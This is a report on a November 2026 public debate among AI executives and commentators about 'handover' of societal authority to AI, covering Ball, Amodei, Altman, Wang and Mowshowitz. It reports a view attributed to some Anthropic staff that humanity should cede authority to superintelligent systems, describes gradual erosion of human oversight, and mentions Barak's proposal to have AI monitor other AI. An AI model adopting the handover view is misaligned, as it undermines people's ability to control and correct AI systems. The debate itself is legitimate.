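The heads of leading AI companies argued publicly about handover in November 2026. In a lecture at Harvard that October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had urged his audience to reject what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines would replace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry held this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, without agreeing that it was good. OpenAI published the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the opinions were his own.

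A week later, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Madison Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited people familiar with the company's internal discussions. In her account, proponents argue that once statistics show AI drives more safely than people, it makes sense for people to drive much less, and they think the same will apply to curing diseases and preventing disasters.

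Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. But he has also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

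Rival executives took the other side without naming the company. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, a Newsweek report (Castro, 2026). Elon Musk, however, had recently repeated his old prediction that people would become "like pet Labradors".

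Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he considered wrong even if it were more efficient. He opposes AI that governs society but often favors AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported his complaint that rivals repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its story, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei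 had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found Amodei's denial that he supported handover consistent with everything else he had said in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought that readers could reasonably infer such support from Amodei's writing and that other leaders of Anthropic had been more explicit.

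All the executives except Musk said that people should stay in control. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful and roughly matches Bales's distinction between power over people and the power to do things. Deciding how to distribute a society's resources would count as governing, while driving a car would count as completing a task, as long as the passengers choose where to go and the authorities can legally take the car off the road.

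But many small delegations to AI could add up to a large one. A hospital that lets AI read its X-rays can go back to human radiologists next month, but not after thirty years without training any. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People might then keep the legal right to overrule the machines without knowing when to use it.

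Mowshowitz thinks this is why the companies' assurances are worth little. He writes that most of their leaders know the public does not want a handover but have no better plan for a world with superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed using well-behaved AI systems to monitor the others and keep them too weak to threaten human control, but he concedes that this would not work at the present pace of development. Mowshowitz considers every alternative to handover at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.
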